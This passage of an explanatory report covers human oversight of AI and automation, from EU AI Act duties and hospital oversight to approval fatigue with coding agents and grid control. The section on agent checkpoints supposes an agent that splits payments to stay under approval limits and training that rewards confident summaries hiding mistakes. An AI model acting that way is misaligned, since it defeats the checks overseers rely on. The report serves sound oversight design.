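The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that governments had not agreed to negotiate one immediately. The new mandate goes further than another round of general discussion, but the convention works by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*).

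## Overseers who review AI systems without operating them

An overseer is responsible for reducing an AI system's risks, often while other people use the system to get work done. Suppose a company uses AI to score recorded job interviews. The hiring manager, who operates the system to fill a post, needs to know whether a particular applicant's score is right, while an overseer needs to know whether the system is treating applicants unfairly. If the software transcribes some accents badly, applicants whose first language isn't English may score lower than they should, but nobody could be sure of that without comparing scores across hundreds of applicants.

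The two jobs also differ in what counts as success. An overseer can do well by switching the system off, even though the manager then has many interviews to watch. Overseers also often get little feedback. A pilot soon sees whether a correction worked, but a company never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. The overseer therefore needs records that the manager could do without, such as scores for different groups and how often managers override the scores, and the authority to act on those records.

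### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. *Article 14* of the Act requires the company that provides such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation using the system) to carry out, or do both. These measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

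The provider must also enable overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Example from the hiring system |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions | Know that poor audio can lower a score |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that a precise score can look more reliable than it is |
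| Interpret the output correctly | Know what a score of 70 means |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Invite an applicant with a low score |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halt the scoring without losing any applications |

The duty on automation bias looks the weakest. Many drivers in the Volvo experiment trusted the car too much despite clear instructions, so a provider that only warns overseers about bias has probably done little to prevent it. An explanatory passage of the Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes a more dependable safeguard, which is to build in limits that the system can't override.

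Article 14 has an extra rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose the system produces 1,000 false matches and each checker wrongly confirms 10 per cent of those they see. If their mistakes were unrelated, 10 false matches would pass both checks. But two people looking at the same pair of similar faces will tend to make the same mistake. If the second checker wrongly confirmed half of the 100 false matches that the first had confirmed, 50 would pass.

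The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the exception can remove the second check where a mistake would do the most harm.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's main duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also monitor the system, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk of the kind the Act defines. These duties matter more now that the EU has softened a general requirement on staff knowledge of AI. Organisations must take measures that support the development of this knowledge, but they no longer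 have to ensure that it is sufficient.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed most of the dates.

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, credit or law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered by EU product-safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
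| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A private clinic could therefore keep using an unchanged diagnostic system from 2027 without these duties ever applying to it.

The EU partly attributed the delay to late technical standards, and it is still unclear how to prove that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers options from simple checklists to costly experiments. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but an inspector has to let the system fail in a realistic trial to find out whether an overseer would press it in time.

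### Three layers in one radiology department

Gaube and colleagues treat oversight as a deliberate activity, so an organisation must assign it to particular people and can't assume that whoever uses the system will do it. They divide oversight into three layers. One of their examples is a radiology department where AI checks CT scans of the head for bleeding and other urgent problems and moves suspicious scans up the queue.

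| | Real-time oversight | Systemic oversight | Compliance oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | The radiologist reading the scan | Senior radiologists, safety staff and the system's designers | Compliance officers and regulators |
| What they monitor | The AI's result, the image and the patient's history | Errors, overrides and delays over weeks or months | Audits, incident reports and negligence claims |
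| What they can do | Correct or ignore the result, or get a second opinion | Retrain the AI, change the workflow or suspend the system | Demand changes, restrict use or withdraw approval |

A hypothetical example shows why the department needs the systemic layer. Suppose 20 radiologists share 100 scans with bleeding each month, and the AI normally misses 5 of them. After a scanner update, it misses 15. The average radiologist used to see one miss every four months and now sees three in the same period, which could easily be bad luck. Across the department, a jump from 5 to 15 is very unlikely to be chance, and someone looking at the monthly total should investigate at once.

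The overseer depends on the radiologists to record the AI's mistakes. If they correct mistakes without recording them, the recorded total stays at zero. When both the AI and the radiologist get a scan wrong, the error is discovered only later, perhaps when the patient returns. Averages can also hide a serious problem in a small group, such as patients who have recently had brain surgery, whose scans are harder for the AI. And if the hospital sends its night-time scans to an outside company with a different AI system, the logs may be in two places.

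When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to the hiring system, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other. The radiology department should therefore name one person who must act when the monthly figures pass a set limit.

The framework also grades oversight by what it can achieve. The least demanding grade is handover, in which people take over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. Suppose scans stop reaching the AI's server one night. The radiologists can still read them, but they first have to notice the failure, and an urgent scan the AI never received looks the same as one it has cleared. The screen should distinguish "nothing found" from "not analysed". The Zurich controller had no such indication that his visual conflict warning was off.

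Error detection is harder because the AI appears to be working and the radiologist has to recognise that a result is wrong. The most demanding grade is synergy, in which people and AI together do better than either would alone. Suppose that, out of 100 scans with bleeding, the AI alone finds 90 and radiologists alone find 92, with equal numbers of false alarms. If radiologists using the AI find 91, they have corrected some of its mistakes, but the department would find more bleeds without the AI. They would have to find at least 93 to reach synergy.

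*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) points out that, in the 2024 meta-analysis of human-AI combinations, combining the two tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. As AI improves, a radiologist who checks every result may therefore add less, while the staff who monitor the AI's performance over time become more important.

### What an overseer needs

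An overseer can have a title, a screen and a stop button and still be unable to do the job. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, argues that an overseer is effective only if four conditions all hold.

| Condition | Meaning | How an organisation might undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The overseer can change what happens | Cases arrive for review after the rejection letters have gone out |
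| Epistemic access | The overseer knows enough about the system, the situation and the effects of intervening | The screen displays a score and nothing else |
| Self-control | The overseer can direct their own attention and actions | Shifts are too long for anyone to stay alert |
| Fitting intentions | The overseer wants to reduce the risk | Bonuses depend on how many cases the overseer approves |

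Checking which condition is unmet helps identify why oversight is failing and which remedy it needs. For example, more training won't help an overseer who has no power to stop the system, and an overseer who has that power must still be able to tell when to use it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers may be able to influence even an overseer's intentions by making the work satisfying enough that people want to do it well.

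Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that how much of each condition is enough depends on the context. A weapon crew with seconds to decide needs information it can use immediately, while an auditor can spend a week reading logs. The conditions therefore can't replace Gaube and colleagues' test of whether oversight makes harm less likely or less severe.

### AI agents and the limits of approval

AI agents carry out long chains of steps, such as editing files, running programs and sending messages. Many agents pause for the user's approval before some steps, which makes the user an overseer as well as an operator. Nobody can check every step for long. If an agent takes 600 steps in an hour and each takes 20 seconds to check, reviewing that hour of work takes 3 hours and 20 minutes.

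Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that this kind of oversight also makes people worse at overseeing. Users who face repeated approval requests stop paying close attention, which the researchers call approval fatigue. Their skills also fade, as Bainbridge warned, so they become less able to recognise mistakes. Software developers who oversee coding agents rely on shortcuts, such as assuming an agent will follow its plan.

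Developers may use people's approvals to train the next version of the agent. If tired users approve whatever comes with a confident, easily skimmed summary, training will reward such summaries, and later mistakes will be harder to see.

Research on older kinds of automation supports the early steps well. The evidence about agents is thinner and includes many developers' accounts of their own experience. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot, but writing an essay is a different task from approving an agent's actions. They present the training loop as a possibility and don't report a measured case of it.

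Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 per cent of permission requests. That could reflect approval fatigue, or careful review of requests that were nearly all harmless. Another Anthropic analysis that year found that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in. That may be sensible, but the figures don't show whether they stepped in at the right moments.

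Mitchell and colleagues recommend testing reviewers by planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many the reviewers catch. They suggest that a reviewer who misses planted errors should take a break, change tasks or retrain. They also propose checking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or fail to get longer when the work gets more complex. They acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure, for instance by leaving a page open for longer.

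Some of the many proposed remedies have better support than others. One is for users to record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, but deciding first showed no benefit in the heart-sound experiment with doctors. Breaks, rotation and a second reviewer look more promising because they don't depend on a tired person noticing that they are tired. It also makes sense to give the review to someone who gains nothing from approving the work.

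Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. The researchers reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The Anthropic figures give the objection some support, since users did change how they worked. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The researchers agree that these help, but point out that a tired reviewer may not read them and that an explanation can be wrong. A third objection is that better-behaved agents will make oversight unnecessary. Even if that is right, organisations need a way to find out when an agent is good enough, and they can't learn this from the approval rate of inattentive reviewers.

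### Checkpoints for consequential actions

Regulators have begun to accept that people can't approve every action an AI agent takes. In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for AI agents that advises organisations to require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before an agent makes a payment or permanently deletes data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a separate document, likewise recommends setting checkpoints according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

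| Agent's action | Human check |
|---|---|
| Reads permitted files or drafts text | Review a sample of the logs later |
| Edits files that have a backup | Review all the related changes together |
| Pays money, deletes data permanently or writes to a customer | Approve beforehand |
| Tries to use a system outside its task | Pause the agent and investigate |

If 2 per cent of the 600 actions need prior approval, the reviewer has 12 decisions to make an hour. One person can realistically do this, since spending three minutes on each decision takes 36 minutes.

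Checkpoints can fail when a series of harmless-looking steps adds up to a harmful one. An agent that needs approval for payments above €1,000 could make twenty payments of €900. The limit should cover the day's total as well as each payment, and software should enforce it because no reviewer would see the separate payments.

The Singapore Consensus also suggests relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is reasonable for actions that people can undo, but a good record can overstate an agent's reliability. After 300 actions without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, or 6 failures an hour at the pace above. The record also omits any failures that reviewers missed.

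When several agents work together, even checkpoints may come too late or lack the necessary context. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight of such systems may be infeasible, and say the systems may need guardrails that developers set before deployment. The person's main job is then to decide in advance what the agents can access.

### When a human check shifts the blame

A nominal overseer can protect an organisation more than the public. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examines 41 policies and argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies call for. He also argues that the policies themselves do harm by making flawed algorithms seem safe to adopt. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the overseer for not catching it.

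Wilson and colleagues note that some protections in Europe's data protection law cover only decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organisation has a reason to claim that a person was involved. The EU's highest court narrowed this gap in 2023 when it ruled that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A lender whose staff approve every score without checking it may therefore have less legal protection than it expects.

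*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the person in this position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator. Elish's cases include Three Mile Island and Air France 447. The prosecution of Rafaela Vasquez, but not Uber, after the death in Tempe also fits the pattern, although she had chosen to watch a television show.

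Blame can be unfair even when the overseer technically had a choice. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt they had known less and contributed less to the crash than those with one. These feelings don't establish who was responsible, but they match a common view in ethics that people are responsible for an outcome only if they helped cause it and understood enough about what they were doing. Fair blame therefore requires causal power and epistemic access, as effective oversight does.

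Defenders of human oversight can reply that Green's criticism applies to badly designed oversight. The AI Act already addresses part of the criticism. Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, so a provider can't use an overseer as an excuse for a poor system. Article 26 makes the deployer responsible for giving overseers authority and support. But the Act doesn't specify how much time an overseer must have for each case, so an organisation could comply with its wording even if its overseers are too busy to disagree with the system.

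Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that critics and regulators both focus too much on one person facing one machine. People judge an AI system better when they can discuss doubtful cases with colleagues, report problems to its developers and hear from those its decisions affect. For instance, a rejected applicant may know that the transcript was wrong when nobody in the company does. This is a good argument for complaint channels and regular case meetings, though Banks doesn't measure how many errors they would catch.

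Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review. That evidence would also help assign blame fairly afterwards. If trials had shown that reviewers needed three minutes per case but managers allowed them only 20 seconds, the managers should answer for the errors the reviewers missed.

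## What explains the differences and how to design for a given role

A designer can estimate six things about a role before building anything, and each might explain why an arrangement that suits one person fails for another. The table gives typical conditions for the nine roles.

| Role | Time to act | Supervised at once | How often trouble occurs | Can a wrong action be undone? | Can the person judge the output independently? | Training |
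|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilot | Seconds to minutes | One aircraft | Very rarely | Only early on | Yes, unless instruments fail too | Long, with simulators |
| Air traffic controller | Seconds to minutes | Many aircraft | Conflicts often, system failures rarely | Until aircraft are close | Yes, from the radar | Long |
| Reactor crew | Half an hour or more | One plant, many systems | Very rarely | Mostly, until fuel is damaged | Only through instruments | Long, with simulators |
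| Car driver | Seconds | One car | Rarely | Not once a crash is close | Yes, by watching the road | A driving licence |
| Remote operator | Seconds to minutes | Dozens of cars | Often, sometimes in surges | Usually, while the car is stopped | Partly, through cameras | Company courses |
| Diagnosing doctor | Minutes to days | One case at a time | About 0.5% of women in breast screening | Often, before treatment starts | Usually, from the image and the patient | Long |
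| Nurse or ward doctor | Minutes to hours | Several patients or wards | Sepsis in about 2–7% of hospital stays | Usually | Yes, at the bedside | Long |
| Weapon crew | Seconds to a minute | Many radar tracks | Few real missiles among many friendly flights | Hardly ever | Seldom | Often narrow drills |
| Overseer | Days to months, or seconds with AI agents | Hundreds of decisions or more | Often unknown | Depends on the decision | Only with good records | Varies |

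### Which factors matter most

The time margin best explains who has to act first. A reactor crew with half an hour can work out what is wrong, but when there are only seconds, either the machine acts or the person needs a simple, safe action that works before they understand the problem. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, observe that people in a crisis can take ten minutes to see what is happening, understand it and act correctly. They don't break this figure down by role, and a pilot can lower the nose sooner. But pilots, controllers, drivers, remote operators and weapon crews often have much less than ten minutes, so designs for these roles shouldn't depend on a full diagnosis.

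Having plenty of time to act allows a good decision but doesn't make one likely. The crew at Three Mile Island took more than two hours to stop the leak because their instruments misled them. The ability to judge the machine's output independently is therefore almost as important as time, because it determines whether a human check adds anything, as the Tornado shootdown showed. Even seeing the problem clearly isn't enough if people think acting is the machine's job, as the drivers in the Volvo experiment did.

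How freely a machine can act alone depends partly on whether its actions can be undone. This is why engineers can let a reactor shut itself down more readily than they can let a weapons battery fire on its own. Designers should compare the harm from acting wrongly with the harm from wrongly failing to act.

Designers need to know how often the dangerous event happens and how often the machine makes mistakes. When the event is rare, most alarms are false, which is the problem ward nurses face. Drivers have a different problem, because people stop looking for the machine's mistakes when those are rare. Someone who checks 50 recommendations a shift, with 1 in 1,000 wrong, will see a mistake about once every 20 shifts and so get very little practice at spotting one.

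The number of things a person supervises matters mainly because each one takes time and attention. A controller can handle a large number more easily than a remote operator because the controller can follow everything continuously. The San Francisco power cut showed that the average number of requests is a poor guide to staffing. A designer should estimate how many vehicles will need help in the worst ten minutes.

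Training explains only some of the differences. It distinguishes pilots from drivers, but very experienced radiologists still got more than half their cases wrong when the AI's advice was wrong. Training also can't supply a missing measurement or give an operator more time before a missile arrives. Safety engineers have long ranked remedies in a similar order, the hierarchy of controls, which Johnsen and Park use. It puts removing the hazard first and training and procedures near the bottom.

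### When two factors conflict

In missile defence, an action that can't be undone should have human approval, but a missile that arrives within seconds may leave no time for it. The best solution is for people to decide earlier, by limiting where, when and against what the weapon may fire. This works only if they can describe the dangerous situation accurately in advance, which the Patriot's programmers failed to do for anti-radiation missiles.

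Base rate and time conflict in any warning system, because earlier alarms leave more time to act but are less often right. Suppose a sepsis alarm six hours ahead is right 1 time in 20, while an alarm one hour ahead is right 1 time in 4. A hospital can use both by matching the response to the strength of the evidence, with a quick bedside check after the first alarm and a doctor's examination after the second. The early response must use few resources and do no harm, because it will usually be unnecessary.

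### Whether people and AI do better together

In theory, a person who can judge the machine's output independently should catch some of its mistakes and improve the result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the broadest test of this. It combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that allowed people alone, AI alone and the two together to be compared.

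Hedges' *g* measures each difference as the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. A positive value means the combination did better.

| Comparison | *g* |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, in tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| The same, in tasks that create something, such as text or images | +0.19 |
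| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

AI therefore helped people on average, but using only the person or only the AI, whichever was better, would have helped more. The figure for creative tasks rests on only 34 of the 370 results, so it could be due to chance, but the difference between creative tasks and choices was statistically significant.

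One set of experiments shows why it matters whether the person or the AI is better alone. The researchers used the same design for three tasks, with an equally accurate AI in each. In two of them, spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in pictures, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time. People alone spotted fake reviews with 55 per cent accuracy and reached 69 per cent with the AI's help, still below the AI alone. They identified birds with 81 per cent accuracy alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. That fits the results, but part of the pattern could come from who made the final decision. People did so in more than 95 per cent of the systems they reviewed, so those who were less accurate than the AI had many chances to overrule its correct answers.

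This evidence applies much more directly to some of the nine roles than to others. In most of the experiments, a person received advice and then made a choice, as a doctor does when diagnosing. Few tested anything like a driver watching for a rare failure. The analysis also excluded tasks that people or AI can't do alone, and the results varied greatly between experiments. The average of −0.23 therefore doesn't predict how a particular combination will perform, but it is a reason to test that combination.

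The same researchers have since built *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents update automatically. It covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Combinations outperformed people alone by 0.53 but did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35, though only 54 experiments allowed the second comparison. The agents may have missed or misread some studies, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, both analyses found this loss, so it is unlikely to be limited to older AI.

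Results in medicine are similar. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians working with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone, although the researchers called the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

Dividing a task between people and AI looks more promising than having both do all of it. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations did better when each handled different parts. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to show a clear benefit. Experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways, so researchers still need to compare divided and shared work on the same task.

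Another possibility is that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In a typical experiment, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and were never told the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback on outcomes.

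| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | +0.12 | −0.17 |
| Studies in which the AI explained its answers | +0.30 | −0.31 |

These figures again compare the combination with whichever of the two, human or machine, did better alone. Only the −0.31 was clearly different from zero, and no study tested feedback by giving it to some participants and withholding it from others. Still, the pattern makes sense because people can't learn which explanations to trust without finding out which answers were right. The need for feedback also helps explain why the value of training varies so much, since an air traffic controller soon sees whether two aircraft have stayed apart, while a radiologist may wait two years to learn about a missed cancer.

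### Whether findings transfer between domains

Designers would save a lot of work if results from one kind of job applied to others. The National Research Council observed in its 1997 report that researchers at the time assumed general principles would hold across domains. One good reason for that assumption is that people have limited attention and monitor reliable machines badly, whether in cockpits, cars or control rooms. Another is that methods transfer. Johnsen and Park describe how other industries adopted aviation's systematic study of human factors and its practice of letting people report honest mistakes without punishment.

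In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) compared decisions in railways, air traffic control and electricity networks. They found the decisions had much in common, especially in rail and air traffic, but their impacts were mostly specific to each domain. They concluded that designers have to reconsider the division of work for each domain or situation.

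The National Research Council warned in the same report that most of the evidence came from cockpits, which is one reason to doubt that it transfers to other domains. Jamieson and Skraaning question whether the existing data can guide design in complex workplaces at all. They also doubt that findings transfer between people in the same room. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) presented results from a simulated reactor control room, where a handheld tool's effect on people's understanding of the plant depended on their role in the crew.

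A dispute over the lumberjack effect, in which more automation makes failures worse, shows how hard it is to test whether findings transfer between domains. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports an experiment in which more automation didn't make licensed reactor crews worse at handling failures. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues object that the experiment didn't test a failure of the automation, because a plant valve failed to close while the automated procedures kept working. They add that the awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current values.

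The objection about the valve is strong, because evidence that automation helps when it works can't show what happens when it breaks. But Wickens and colleagues also concede that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex workplaces, and they call the question open. Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020).

Pak (2026) raises the opposite concern in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*. Researchers established the classic effects with trained people doing well-defined tasks, whereas nearly a billion people now use generative AI without training, for almost anything. The effects could be weaker in reactor crews and stronger in chatbot users, or take a different form.

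The ways in which people fail seem similar enough across domains that a designer can use what is known about one domain to decide what to look for in another. But how often people fail, and how long they take to recover, depends on the work, so the designer has to measure both again in the new domain. Even within medicine, Epic's sepsis model needed very different thresholds in different health systems.

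### A design procedure

These steps are ordered to avoid wasted work. For example, time comes before accuracy because there is no point in testing whether a person's review improves a decision if the person can't review it in time.

1. List the decisions in the job, who is responsible for each and what harm a wrong one could do.
2. Measure the time margin for each decision. Use realistic failures with all their alarms, and plan for the slower users.
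3. If the margin is negative, try to lengthen the time available or shorten the time needed. If that isn't enough, let the machine act within limits that people set beforehand.
4. If the margin is positive, test people alone, the machine alone and both together. Have a person approve the outputs only where this improves the result or prevents harm that the test can't measure.
5. Divide the work separately for each person who uses or oversees the system.
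6. Design displays and alarms around each person's decisions, and set alarm thresholds using the base rate and the time staff have.
7. Make the automation fail without warning in a trial, and count how many users notice and recover in time.
8. Introduce the system gradually, and return to step 2 whenever conditions change.

The fifth step is easy to rush. Palanque points out in *A Groupware and Automation Design Perspective on HumanS-AutomationS Teaming* that most work on the subject covers one operator with one automated system, although an airliner has two pilots and several systems. He describes a framework that separates five things a designer must assign: tasks, resources such as information, authority, responsibility for results, and the right to transfer control. Separating them exposes bad combinations, such as the one before the crash in Tempe, where the test operator was responsible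 for preventing a collision but the software didn't notify her that it had delayed braking.

For the first and sixth steps, Johnsen and Park recommend safety-critical task analysis, in which designers study how people actually do the work and where a mistake would be dangerous. They also cite a 2015 British finding that companies became permanently more willing to consider human factors when regulations required it. Without such regulations, companies may skip these steps because the costs come during development and the benefit is avoiding an accident later.

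### A power grid where AI recommends switching

Electricity transmission is a useful test of the procedure because it isn't one of the nine roles. A power line that carries too much current overheats. If the overload persists, the line may disconnect, and its power moves to other lines, which can overload in turn. Leyli-abadi and colleagues warn that such a cascade can end in a large blackout.

Grid operators can often relieve a congested line by switching connections inside a substation to reroute power. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) describes this as cheap and flexible but notes that operators seldom use it. It cites an estimate that congestion cost Europe about €4 billion in 2023.

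One obstacle is the number of choices. Suppose a substation has two busbars, the metal conductors that join its lines together, and ten connections that can each go to either busbar. That allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings, but only 512 distinct arrangements, since swapping the two busbars changes nothing. Two such substations have 512 × 512 = 262,144 arrangements. A computer can search these far faster than a person, but *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) points out that operators must also be able to check the computer's recommendations.

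At least one control room already uses such a tool. GridOptions, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe, looks as far as 24 hours ahead and offers several plans for avoiding congestion, with the advantages and disadvantages of each. The operators choose a plan and do the switching. It is sensible to have the computer search for plans and people weigh the consequences. The tool still needs better estimates of its own uncertainty, and the researchers want it to prove reliable before anyone gives it more control.

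Suppose a company wants AI to help with sudden overloads as well. The figures from here on are illustrative. An overloaded line disconnects after 15 minutes. The operator needs 2 minutes to notice the overload, 3 to understand it, 3 to choose a remedy and 1 to carry it out, for a total of 9 minutes.

| | Lines with spare capacity | Lines run closer to their limits |
|---|---|---|
| Time before the line disconnects | 15 minutes | 8 minutes |
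| Time the operator needs | 9 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Time margin | 6 minutes | −1 minute |
| Who acts on the overload | The operator, with the AI's advice | The AI, within limits set beforehand |

In the first column, advice is enough, but the company should still check that operators improve on the AI's recommendations. Suppose operators face 200 overloads in a simulator, and the AI recommends a good remedy for 180 of them. If the operators correct 12 of its 20 mistakes but replace 9 of its good remedies with bad ones, they make 183 good decisions, slightly better than the AI alone. If they correct the same 12 but replace 18 good remedies, they make only 174, and the company should find out why before it relies on their approval. After each case, the simulator should show what the other choice would have done, so that operators learn when to trust the advice.

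The second column could result from the tool's success. Because switching now relieves overloads so well, the company sends more power through the same lines. When one line fails, its neighbours start from a higher load, overheat faster and disconnect after 8 minutes. The AI is as accurate and the operators as skilled as before, but they can no longer act in time.

The company could restore the margin by running the lines less full. It could also improve the display. If that cut 2 minutes from the operator's time, it would leave a margin of 1 minute, which a single phone call could use up. If the company wants the extra capacity, the machine has to act.

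People then decide earlier. They might allow the AI to use only arrangements that engineers have already simulated, ban switching in any substation where a maintenance crew is working, and limit the AI to two switching actions an hour. Each new arrangement must also leave the grid able to survive the loss of any one line. If no permitted action meets these conditions, the system should immediately begin a prepared fallback, such as changing the output of certain power stations, and alert the operator.

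*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) proposes a similar division, based on argument rather than experiment. Machines would handle balancing that takes milliseconds, a human would have to approve restoring service after a failure, and people would set the goals and limits in a crisis. A large outage could therefore need all three arrangements at once.

The AI could also show its plan and wait until the fifth minute to act, in case the operator knows a reason to stop it. This veto is useful, but safety can't depend on it, because an operator who needs 8 minutes to notice, understand and decide won't have finished by then.

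Three people now work with the same system and need different things from it.

| | Control-room operator | Day-ahead planner | Model's maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides | Which plan to use when there is time, and when to suspend automatic switching | How full to run the lines tomorrow, and which actions the AI may take | When to retrain, update or withdraw the model |
| Sees | Each line's load, the minutes left, the current mode and the AI's next action | Forecasts, maintenance work and the simulated result of each permitted action | Recommendations, overrides and outcomes over weeks |
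| Can stop | One action, or all automatic switching immediately | Any action or substation on tomorrow's list | The model itself, in every control room that uses it |

The planner's decision about how full to run the lines also sets the operator's time margin. The planning screen should therefore show that margin next to the money saved, and the planner should need the control room's agreement before letting the margin become negative. The maintainer oversees the system over a longer period and can find faults that no operator would see, such as bad advice that occurs only on windy nights.

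The choice between advice and automatic action could change with the workload. Johnson's meta-analysis of industrial studies in *Teaming With Technology* (2025) found that automation that adjusts the division of work reduced operators' workload and moderately improved performance. But an operator who is wrong about the current mode could wait for the machine while it waits for them, or trigger an action by mistake, as happened before a Patriot missile hit the F/A-18. It would be safer if the planner set the mode for each period in advance and the control room always displayed it.

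If the operator presses the stop button to suspend automatic switching while the lines are nearly full, the operator will have only 8 minutes to deal with the next overload, a job that takes 9. Pressing the button should therefore also start reducing the load on those lines until the operator again has enough time. The company should rehearse this with real crews before it runs the lines any fuller. In the rehearsal, the AI should be made to choose a bad action without warning, and the company should time how long the crews take to stop it and bring the load down.
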